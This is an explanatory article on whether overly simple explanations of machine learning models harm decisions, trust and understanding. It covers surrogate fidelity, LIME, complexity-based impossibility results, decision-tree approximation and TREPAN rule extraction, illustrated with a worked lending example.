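# Whether overly simple explanations of machine learning models harm performance, trust and understanding

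## What a simplified explanation is and how it can be too simple

A simplified explanation of a machine learning model is a short account of how the model arrives at its outputs, for people who cannot follow the model itself. It may be a single if-then rule, a small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in an answer) or a few highlighted words. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that produces these accounts, mostly accept that an account has to be short to be useful. They disagree about how short it can get before it harms predictions and decisions, users' trust, or users' understanding of the model.

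The models being explained are black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term for functions that are too complicated for any human to understand and for those that their owners keep secret. Deep neural networks are usually black boxes because they are so complicated, while COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is one because its owner keeps it secret.

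### Why people explain black boxes

Engineers want to find faults that a good test score hides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a widely used explanation method, and tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen messages right. LIME's short list of influential words was enough to show that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

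People want to know why a decision went against them and what they could change. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The court added that providing the algorithm alone would not be enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. European law therefore requires a simplified explanation that still describes how the decision was actually made.

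### A lender's model and two short accounts of it

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with an income above 40,000 and debt below 10,000, and also anyone with a guarantor, a person who promises to repay if the borrower does not. Real credit models use many more inputs, but this one is small enough to check by hand. The table compares the model's decisions on a hundred applicants with two short explanations: the rule "approved if income is above 40,000" (otherwise refused), and the statement "income above 40,000 with debt below 10,000 is approved".

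| Applicants | Number | Model's decision | Prediction from the income rule | What follows from the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, low debt | 50 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Higher income, high debt, guarantor | 2 | Approved | Approved | Nothing |
| Higher income, high debt, no guarantor | 8 | Refused | Approved | Nothing |
| Lower income, guarantor | 6 | Approved | Refused | Nothing |
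| Lower income, no guarantor | 34 | Refused | Refused | Nothing |

The income rule is a surrogate model, a simpler model built to imitate a black box and shown to people as an explanation of it. Its fidelity is the share of applicants for whom it gives the same output as the lender's model, here 86 out of 100. Accuracy is how often the predictions of a model or a set of rules are correct, in this case about who repays. If all six of the lower-income applicants with guarantors defaulted, the income rule's predictions for them would be correct even though they differed from the model's.

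### The main ways to simplify

Surrogates often come from rule extraction, which turns a trained model, usually a neural network, into if-then rules or a decision tree. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) lists several such methods and notes that in most cases they trade fidelity for ease of understanding. Some produce "M-of-N" rules, which apply when at least M out of N conditions hold. A surrogate can describe the model's behaviour on all inputs (global) or only on one input and those close to it (local). Among the 40 lower-income applicants, the local rule "approved if there is a guarantor" matches the lender's model every time. If it were used as a global rule, it would be wrong about everyone without a guarantor among the 50 low-debt, higher-income applicants.

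Another approach is to give only a few of many reasons. US lenders do this whenever they turn down an applicant. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the notice rule, requires them to disclose the "principal reasons" for a refusal and says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. But the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

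Highlighting simplifies even further. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. Rudin objects that it omits what the classifier does with those parts. She shows maps for a photograph of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". Highlights and importance scores also have to be tested differently from surrogates. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that one can compare a surrogate's prediction with the model's, whereas a list of importance scores does not by itself yield a prediction.

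### Saying something false and leaving something out

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed two terms from logic to distinguish ways an explanation can fall short. Soundness is the extent to which each part of the explanation is true of the system. Completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system, though some authors use the term for accurate description in general. The income rule is not fully sound because it is false for 14 people. The statement about income and debt is fully sound but incomplete because it covers only 50.

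An explanation of a real black box inevitably loses some fidelity. Rudin argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be the model itself, making the original unnecessary. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) formalizes this point as a theorem about description length, and *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) takes it as a starting point. A falsehood in an explanation is not always a mistake, since scientists deliberately use false idealizations to bring out what matters.

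Fidelity is a poor measure of soundness, though, because it measures only how often the outputs match, not whether the model reached them in the way described. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Since race is correlated with both, a surrogate that predicts arrest from race could imitate such a model fairly well. The statement "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then match the model's outputs but misdescribe how it computed them. Rudin would call such a surrogate a summary of predictions and reserve the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model does.

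An average also doesn't show which applicants the errors affect. The income rule is wrong for all six lower-income applicants with guarantors, even though it matches the model at similar rates for higher-income applicants (52 of 60, or 87%) and lower-income applicants (34 of 40, or 85%). Subhash and colleagues call similar agreement with the model across groups homogeneity, and they link it to fairness when the groups differ by a sensitive trait. The lender's figures show that a check of homogeneity depends on choosing the right groups, and someone who has seen only the income rule has no reason to check applicants with guarantors separately.

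Leaving details out of an explanation is safe only if readers know which cases the explanation covers. Suppose a reader takes the true statement about income and debt and assumes that the model refuses everyone else. This false rule agrees with the model on 92 applicants, more than the income rule does, but it is wrong about all eight people whom the model approved because of a guarantor.

Recent work suggests that people fill gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They showed each person three standard explanations, one at a time, and asked questions that none of the three could fully answer alone. Participants correctly read the information they were given, but they rarely noticed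 when the answer was missing and made assumptions instead. One explanation gave the smallest changes that would have led to a better score. Seven of the nine took the factors in it to be the most important ones for the original score, although the explanation did not show this. Seeing all three explanations side by side did not reliably correct the mistakes. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common the error is. The researchers then ran an online study with 316 people, testing a chat system that first told users what their explanation could not support and then gave them one that could. The system significantly improved users' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

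Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe the same gap from the applicant's side. A bank refuses a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in her account and advises her to raise the balance to 14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above 14,000 would also be enough and that being 34 will not matter. The bank's advice is formally correct, but it guarantees neither if the model is complex. They propose a card that states how far the advice holds and which changes could invalidate it. The card adds a few sentences about the explanation's limits without describing the model more fully.

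### The formula behind many local explanations

Most of these choices happen inside an algorithm. LIME picks its explanation of a prediction by solving

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[ L_x(f, g) + C(g) \big]$$

Here $x$ is the case to explain, $f$ is the black box, and $G$ is a family of simple models such as short weighted sums or small trees. $L_x$ measures infidelity, or how badly a candidate $g$ imitates $f$. The subscript $x$ means that errors near $x$ count for more than errors far away, which makes the explanation local. $C(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of inputs with a non-zero weight. The chosen model $g^{*}$ has the lowest total of infidelity and complexity penalty.

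To explain how a black-box model classified a text, LIME deletes words at random to make many variants, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to variants close to the original. It then selects a small set of words and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs by least squares. For text, the complexity penalty is zero up to K words and infinite beyond that. Ribeiro and colleagues held K constant and left other values to future work, so they chose the explanation's length rather than basing it on findings about readers.

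The penalty can favor a simpler explanation with lower fidelity, as the lender's model shows. Each explanation's total is its number of mismatches across the 100 applicants, all weighted equally, plus a fixed penalty per condition. Approving everyone takes no conditions and produces 42 mismatches, the income rule takes one and produces 14, and the full rule takes three and produces none. The full rule has the lowest total if the penalty per condition is below 7, the income rule if it is between 7 and 28, and approving everyone if it is above 28. The preferred explanation therefore depends on the weight given to a reader's effort, even when the model and applicants stay the same.

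Two rules of middling length, "income above 40,000 and debt below 10,000, otherwise refused" and "income above 40,000, or a guarantor", each have 8 mismatches, so the formula gives them the same score. But the first would lead a reader to wrongly expect refusal for eight people, some of whom might never apply, while the second would lead a reader to wrongly expect approval for eight others. Which mistake is worse depends on the explanation's purpose, which neither term of the formula includes.

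### The case for brevity

However, each added condition makes an explanation harder to follow. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts that the psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, give or take two, and that Nelson Cowan lowered the figure in 2001 to about four, give or take one. Rudin, who is critical of simplified explanations, uses Miller's figure to argue for models with few terms. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly argue that if hundreds or thousands of inputs affect a prediction, nobody can understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight.

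Readers also have limited time and interest, as Kulesza and colleagues note. They cite work from 1990 in which brief instructions combined with hands-on exploration taught programmers to understand Smalltalk programs up to a hundred times faster than conventional teaching did, though the exploration may account for much of that gain. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports more direct evidence from a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, in which larger explanations slowed the 100 participants down and left them less satisfied.

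People also keep explanations short when talking to each other. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), which draws on psychology and social science, people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They give one or two causes, and listeners can usually fill in the rest. This is probably the best argument for short explanations, but it depends on listeners sharing the speaker's background knowledge. The participants Xuan and colleagues interviewed had no such knowledge of how the explanations worked.

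None of this justifies the income rule. The lender's full rule has three conditions, which is within even Cowan's estimate, so cutting it to one gains little and adds 14 errors. The case for cutting is far stronger with a neural network that uses hundreds of inputs, where giving the full rule isn't an option.

### Three harms, and two senses of performance

"Performance" can mean the model's accuracy or the quality of a person's decisions. A simplification affects the model's accuracy only if someone uses it in place of the model. If the lender adopted the income rule, 14 decisions would change, and whether lending got worse would depend on who repaid. Replacing a complex model with a simple one doesn't always reduce accuracy. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An explanation of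 the three-rule model can be exact because the simple rules are the model itself.

When the black box stays in use, a simplified explanation can only do harm by influencing people's decisions. A loan officer who knows the income rule might overturn a sound approval because the applicant earns 30,000. The officer might also accept a bad approval because the stated reason seems sensible. Following an AI's advice when it is wrong is called overreliance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which rule-based explanations made people follow the AI more, even when it was wrong, and did not significantly improve their results.

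Overly simple explanations can raise users' trust too much or lower it too far. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) calls it "fundamentally unethical" to offer a simplified description to increase trust when users cannot understand its limits. In the 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, users lost confidence in the explanations themselves when they were very unsound.

An explanation harms understanding when it harms a person's mental model, the picture of how a system works that lets them predict and correct it. Comprehensibility is easy to confuse with understanding. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines comprehensibility by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model to new cases. The income rule does very well on that test, but an officer who applies it flawlessly will still be wrong about the lender's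 model 14 times in 100.

The same authors use "plausibility" to mean how readily people accept an explanation. Their example is machine-made rules for which cities have a high quality of living. People in a 2012 study rated "has hosted the summer Olympics" highly and gave low marks to a rule about having at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000, although both rules are easy to apply and both picked out good cities in the data. The income rule would probably seem plausible, since people expect a lender to consider income.

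## Mathematical results on how much a simpler explanation must leave out

The income rule is wrong about 14 of the lender's 100 applicants, but a better short rule might exist. Several researchers have tried to prove when some loss is unavoidable, however well someone designs the explanation. Such proofs need a measure of simplicity that works equally well for trees, rules and weighted sums.

### The shortest program for a model

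Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a given function. A table of the lender's decision for every combination of income, debt and guarantor would fill many pages, but three conditions generate the whole table, so the lender's model has low Kolmogorov complexity. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the function. No general method can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every function.

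In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Shrisha Rao uses this measure to define two quantities for a model $f$:

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \min_{K(g) \le k} E(f, g) \qquad\qquad \kappa_f(\delta) = \min \{\, k : E(f,g) \le \delta \text{ for some } g \text{ with } K(g) \le k \,\}$$

Here $K(g)$ is the complexity of an explanation $g$, and $E(f,g)$ is its error, either its average disagreement with the model $f$ or its worst disagreement on any input. The quantity $\varepsilon_f(k)$ is the least error possible for an explanation of at most $k$ bits, and $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is the fewest bits needed to keep the error within $\delta$.

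Rao's central theorem is that an explanation $g$ must differ from the model $f$ on at least one input if its complexity is lower by more than a fixed constant. If $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$. The complexity of $f$ would then be no higher than that of $g$, which contradicts the assumption that $g$ is simpler.

This is nearly a restatement of the definition, since a model with a complexity of 1,000 bits is one that no 900-bit program can reproduce. The theorem doesn't specify how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or by how much. Rao uses it to derive a lower limit on the worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible change in any single output. For a yes-or-no model, that means at least one wrong answer. For a model that outputs a number, the limit is zero, because the output can be off by an arbitrarily small amount.

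Rao then argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can follow and negligible error. This conclusion follows only if the error becomes substantial as the gap in complexity grows, which the theorem does not establish.

The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model, not with the model as built. A much shorter program may compute the same thing as a network with a billion weights, in which case an explanation could be exact and still far smaller than the network.

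### Average error and inputs that never occur

Rao also states that every explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero. This is false when some inputs never occur. Suppose the lender's software contains a table of 10,000 arbitrary decisions from an old test, all for applicants with negative debts. The shortest program for the whole model has to reproduce that table, so it is long. The three-condition rule is much shorter and matches the model on every real applicant, so its average error is zero.

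The mistake is in how the proof handles such inputs. Rao replaces the model with a simpler function that agrees with it wherever inputs occur, then argues that this function plus a list of corrections would describe the model in fewer bits than its shortest possible description. But the corrections can take up as many bits as the replacement saved, as in the lender's case, where they are the whole table.

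The claim does hold if there are finitely many inputs and each has a nonzero chance of occurring. Even then, the error can be tiny. If the table applied to one applicant in a million, leaving it out would cause at most one mismatch per million applicants.

Real data usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, which strengthens the case for simple explanations. Rao shows how this can reduce the size of an explanation when a model's output changes gradually. One can explain such a model by dividing the inputs into small cells and giving one value for each cell. Halving the tolerated error doubles the number of divisions along each input, so with ten inputs the number of cells grows about a thousandfold. If the data lie close to a structure with fewer dimensions, the number of cells needed depends on those dimensions instead of the number of inputs. Data with 1,000 measurements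 per case might then need an explanation only about as large as one for 10 inputs.

Explanations of these lengths are sufficient, but much shorter ones may also work. For example, a model that gives everyone the same score also counts as changing gradually, and a single number is enough to describe it.

### Counting the short programs

A counting argument shows that almost no yes-or-no function of ten yes-or-no inputs can be explained exactly by a program of 100 bits or fewer. The inputs have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible combinations, and a function can give either answer for each, so there are $2^{1024}$ such functions. There are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of up to 100 bits, and each computes at most one function.

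Tolerating some errors does not change this much. For any given function, at most about $2^{480}$ functions disagree with it on 10% of the inputs or fewer. That figure comes from counting the ways to flip up to 102 of the 1,024 answers. Programs of up to 100 bits therefore come within 10% of at most about

$$2^{101} \times 2^{480} = 2^{581}$$

functions. A function picked at random has less than one chance in $2^{440}$ of being among them. Coming within 10% of even half the functions would take programs of more than 540 bits. At 25% disagreement, the same calculation gives about 190 bits.

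Rao has a theorem of this kind but overstates it. Rao claims that, for almost all yes-or-no functions of $n$ binary inputs, any explanation of up to roughly $2^n - n$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. With ten inputs, that limit is about 1,014 bits. But a program could store 600 of the 1,024 answers and give the more common answer for the other 424. It would need little more than 600 bits and be wrong on at most 212 inputs, or 21%. The proof works only up to about $0.18 \times 2^n$ bits, or roughly 180 bits for ten inputs.

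Trained models, however, are not random functions. A random function's answer for one input is unrelated to its answers for others, so training data would not help predict new cases. A model that predicts new cases well must reflect some regularity, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. Functions with short explanations are therefore extremely rare among all functions, but they may be common among the models people use. To find out how much fidelity is lost when rules are extracted from a real network, researchers have to measure it.

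### An inequality for systems with long outputs

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, take the model's performance into account as well. Their result covers systems that choose outputs according to probabilities, such as chatbots and image generators. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every output to any desired precision. For every input $x$ and output $y$, they prove that

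$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log(\ell + 1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

Here $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$, and $\ell$ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with $x$. $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$, and $c$ is a fixed constant. The first term is the prediction loss, which is small when the model assigns the correct output a high probability. The average of $C$ over real inputs and outputs measures how complex the environment is.

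The inequality follows from a link between prediction and data compression. Given a completely faithful explanation, a program can compute all the model's probabilities and assign shorter codes to likelier outputs, so encoding $y$ takes about $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The explanation and the code for $y$ together form a program that produces $y$ from $x$, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program, apart from small terms. If the shortest program is 5,000 bits long and the model's loss on $y$ is 1,000 bits, the explanation must be at least about 4,000 bits long.

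Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model in a complex environment cannot perform well and also have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. They do not define interpretability, but they argue that an explanation must at least be short for people to understand it. Since few users would give up performance or interpretability, they recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the behaviour that matters for the application. They also want AI governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. They allow an exception where a surrogate can replace the model and users accept worse performance.

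The recommendation is sensible for chatbots, but the inequality can support it only when outputs are long, which is a narrower range of cases than they suggest. The shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output, because the program can contain it. For the lender's yes-or-no decisions, $C$ is only a few bits, so the inequality sets no meaningful limit on the explanation.

Even a long output may be complex only because of chance. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses usually has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. A perfect model of the coin also has a loss of 1,000 bits, so "each toss is fair and independent" can be a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang point out that loss and complexity are not always this close. For real text, they only hypothesize that no short program could model it well, based on how poorly text generators worked before large language models.

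Suzuki and Wang's theorem also covers only completely faithful explanations. It does not establish how much a partly faithful explanation must lose, although nearly all the explanations people receive are partly faithful.

### When a small tree is enough

The size of a decision tree is easier to measure than the length of the shortest program. Its depth is the largest number of questions between the start and an answer. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied how deep a tree must be to imitate a yes-or-no classifier when it can use only a given family of simple questions. They proved that, if the family is not too flexible, exactly one of these statements is true:

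- For some distributions of inputs, no tree comes arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can come as close as one likes under any distribution, but the accuracy required does not by itself put a limit on their depth.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy short of perfection.

They illustrate this with a classifier that answers "yes" for points inside a circle. Questions about horizontal position alone cannot separate a point inside the circle from one directly above it and outside, but questions about which side of a straight line a point lies on can, if the lines may run at any angle. The closer the data points lie to the circle's edge, the more lines the tree needs. If there is an empty ring around the edge, the outline of a polygon with a limited number of sides fits within the ring and separates all the data.

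How closely a tree can match the lender's model depends on the available questions. A tree that tests only income cannot separate applicants with equal incomes but different debts, however many questions it contains. If the questions also cover debt and guarantors, a tree of depth three matches the model exactly.

Surprisingly, there is no middle case in which the necessary depth rises steadily with the accuracy required. The proof builds on boosting, which combines weak classifiers into a strong one. Suppose trees of some fixed depth can beat a coin toss by a set margin on every distribution. Then a majority vote among a limited number of them classifies every case in a finite sample correctly, and one can rewrite the vote as a single deeper tree whose maximum depth does not depend on the sample size.

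This does not guarantee a readable tree, because the fixed depth might be in the hundreds. The tree may also have to change with the distribution and the accuracy required, and Bressan and colleagues do not address how hard the tree is to find. A classifier that small trees cannot approximate well on some distributions may still have a good small tree for the applicants a lender actually sees.

### Why local explanations are cheaper

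A local explanation never needs to be more complex than a global one with the same worst-case error, because the global explanation would also work locally. Rao proves this, then makes a stronger claim about models whose output changes gradually: the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the size of the area it covers. The proof works for areas so small that the output hardly changes, where "the output is about the same as in this case" is accurate enough. Rao divides larger areas into cells but does not count the bits needed to give each cell its value.

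In those very small areas, the explanation adds almost nothing to the prediction itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that this problem is widespread. They start with all the models that a user thinks possible and keep those that make the same prediction for the case in question. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the range of predictions these models could make for other cases.

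Suppose a user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth. Günther and colleagues prove that several popular explanations are then uninformative:

- SHAP scores, which divide a prediction among the inputs
- rules that have exceptions
- ordinary counterfactuals, which are examples of changed inputs that would lead to a different decision

A sufficiently deep tree can fit any of these explanations by treating a few tiny regions in a particular way, and its predictions for all other cases can be anything. More explanations of the same type do not help if their number is finite and their rules do not overlap. All three types become informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth.

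A rule without exceptions is informative even for a tree of unlimited depth, because it determines the output for every input in a region. For example, the lender's rule might be that lower-income applicants with a guarantor are approved. A counterfactual is also informative if it is certain to be the nearest case with a different decision, but practical search methods do not guarantee this.

The standard is strict because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. Someone who knows that a rule is right for 95% of the applicants it covers has good reason to rely on it for the next one, but Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can still help engineers find faults, and their results apply to tabular data, not text. The results still show why advice like the bank's, to raise a balance to 14,000, guarantees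 so little to an applicant who does not know how simple the model is.

### Shortening an explanation at no cost

Some simplifications lose nothing that the reader needs. The lender's model might be a tree that tests income, then debt, then whether there is a guarantor. An applicant with a high income, high debt and a guarantor would go through all three tests. But if a guarantor is enough for approval whatever the income and debt, the explanation can leave out the other two conditions.

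Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, give an example from a published tree that classifies tic-tac-toe positions. One path through the tree tests five yes-or-no inputs, but two of them are enough to determine the output, which is the same for all eight combinations of the other three. A rule with only those two conditions is therefore just as sound as the five-condition rule and more complete, because it covers eight of the 32 possible combinations of inputs rather than one.

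Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that a path in a decision tree can contain any number of conditions when one would be enough to determine the answer, even in the smallest possible tree for a function. They also gave a fast algorithm for shortening a path. It drops one condition at a time, checks whether the remaining ones would allow a different answer, and puts the condition back if they would.

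In their 2023 tests, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found data sets where about 60% of the conditions were redundant on average, in trees built by a tool designed to produce interpretable models. For rule lists, the average reached about 50%. They also found that at least 10 of the 19 conditions were unnecessary on one path of a tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, which other researchers had published in 2020.

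This is consistent with Rao's theorem because the theorem concerns explanations that stand in for the model on every input, while a shortened path explains only the cases it covers. The shortened path omits some of the tests the tree carried out, so an engineer checking the software might still want the full path.

### Whether the missing part matters

Proofs can measure what an explanation leaves out, in bits, mismatches or possibilities that remain open, but people have to decide which losses are serious. Rao allows for this by proposing separate requirements for each purpose, with their own relevant inputs, tolerable error and maximum complexity. Mathematics can then show whether any explanation meets those requirements, though people still have to judge whether the requirements are right.

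For an applicant with a low income and no guarantor, the income rule correctly predicts refusal, so its error is zero. But it leaves out that the lender would have approved her with a guarantor, which may be the most useful thing she could learn.

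## Rule extraction: what is lost when a model is rewritten as rules or a tree

Researchers have been turning neural networks into if-then rules since the end of the 1980s, so rule extraction provides the oldest measurements of what is lost when a model is simplified. Stephen Gallant built expert systems, programs that give specialist advice, around a neural network instead of handwritten rules. Users could not see how the network reached its advice, so Gallant added a routine that extracted rules from it. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the field to that routine.

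Some later methods went through a network unit by unit, wrote rules for each unit and combined them. Others learned rules only from the network's inputs and outputs. In their 1995 survey of these methods, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed four criteria for judging the extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training runs classify new cases in the same way. Researchers usually measured comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

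Counting conditions is easy, but the count is only a proxy for comprehensibility. Testing whether people follow smaller models better requires experiments with people. Consistency matters to anyone who retrains a model regularly, because without it a bank could give its customers new rules every month even though its decisions hardly changed.

### How TREPAN builds a tree

The unit-by-unit methods often produced far too many rules for anyone to read. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which needs only the network's answers and lets the user set a maximum size for the tree. It works as follows:

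1. TREPAN runs the network on every training example and replaces the true answers with the network's. From then on the tree learns to predict the network, not the world.
2. It chooses where in the tree to add the next question. Each candidate spot gets a score, which is the share of all cases that reach it multiplied by the share of those that the tree gets wrong about the network. A spot that 40% of cases reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. It comes before a spot that 10% of cases reach with 70% fidelity, which scores 0.03.
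3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples reach that spot, TREPAN invents more and has the network classify them. It draws the value of each input at random, in line with how common the value is in the training data, and respects the answers to all the earlier questions on the path.
4. It finds the single yes-or-no question that best separates the network's classes. It then tries to improve the question by turning it into an M-of-N test, adding one condition at a time.
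5. It stops dividing a group of cases once it is 95% confident that the network gives at least 95% of them the same answer. It stops growing the whole tree at the size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

The invented cases are TREPAN's main advantage. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples as the tree gets deeper, so it chooses the lower questions from little data, while TREPAN can always generate more cases and label them with the network. The drawback is that TREPAN draws each input separately, so it may invent a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience and then use one of its 15 questions to imitate how the network treats such people.

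### What the extracted trees kept

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where copying of a gene starts), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Questions in TREPAN tree | Questions in C4.5 tree |
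|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

Rewriting the network as a small tree lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3 percentage points. The extracted trees were still more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. This is good evidence for simplification, because a person who needs a small tree may get a better one by first training a network and then building a tree that imitates it.

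Counting questions understates the complexity of TREPAN's trees, because one M-of-N question can contain many conditions. TREPAN's promoter trees had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2), and only its protein-coding trees had far fewer (36 against 155). The networks were very small by later standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

In the promoter result, the tree gave the correct answer more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases, and because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them was right each time. The network was 3 points more accurate overall, so these disagreements must consist of about 8.65% of all cases where the network was right and about 5.65% where the tree was right. The network was wrong on 9.4% of all cases, so the tree gave the correct answer on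 about 60% of the network's errors. An engineer who read the tree to find the network's weaknesses would have missed most of them.

### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Zhou described this conflict in general terms and called it the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Take a network that is right on 90 of 100 two-class cases, and rules that agree with it on 95. If four of the five disagreements fall on the network's errors, the rules correct four mistakes and add one:

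$$90 + 4 - 1 = 93$$

The rules are now more accurate than the network. Raising their fidelity to 100% would lower their accuracy to 90%, because they would then copy all ten of the network's errors. If only one of the five disagreements was on a case the network got wrong, the rules would still have 95% fidelity but would be 87% accurate. Rules with 95% fidelity to this network can be anywhere from 85% to 95% accurate, depending on where the disagreements fall.

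In 2003 Zhou and colleagues published an extraction method that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy with one setting, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy with another. The four criteria of 1995 gave no basis for choosing between the settings. Several other groups also found that their rules did better on new cases than the networks they came from.

Zhou proposes deciding first what the rules are for. If the aim is an accurate model that people can read, the network is only a tool for making it, and the rules should not be judged on their fidelity to it. Accuracy should not count when the aim is to understand the network, and rules that do better than the network are then a bad sign because they do not show how it works.

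The choice matters for the income rule too. If the six lower-income applicants with guarantors all defaulted, the lender would have a reason to consider using the rule to make decisions. That would not be a reason to show it to applicants, because anyone with a low income and a guarantor would expect a refusal when the model would approve them.

*Am I Building a White Box Agent* (Bewley, 2020) argues that researchers still mix up the two aims, and that this does more harm when the model controls something. In an experiment from the same year, Bewley and colleagues trained trees to imitate programs that drove simulated cars. The largest trees chose the same action as the original program in more than 99.9% of unseen cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. How often a tree matches individual actions is a weak guide here because errors build up. One slightly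 different turn of the wheel puts the car in a position the original program would never have reached, so the tree has no examples of it to learn from.

More recent work finds the same gap for models that predict numbers. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's predictions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, this surrogate scored 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the real costs. The network scored 0.87 against the real costs, and a linear model trained directly on them scored 0.78. The comparison between the two linear models needs some caution, because if both were the best possible fits to the same cases, the figures would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network's score to about 0.98. Either the network was poorly trained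 or the two linear models were not fitted and tested on equal terms.

Eshbaugh's test on California house prices is more convincing. Eshbaugh trained the network on areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in those areas and in the richest tenth. But the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle-income areas and better in the richest ones, so fidelity alone could not have shown which model to use.

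Some developers still treat the accuracy of extracted rules as a measure of their fidelity to the original model. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) presents a method whose rules were 94% accurate, against 96.3% for the network and 84.4% for an ordinary decision tree, and treats the accuracy of the rules as a sign of high fidelity. The method did very well at producing accurate rules, but with accuracies of 94% and 96.3%, the rules could agree with the network on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of cases.

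### What a size limit costs

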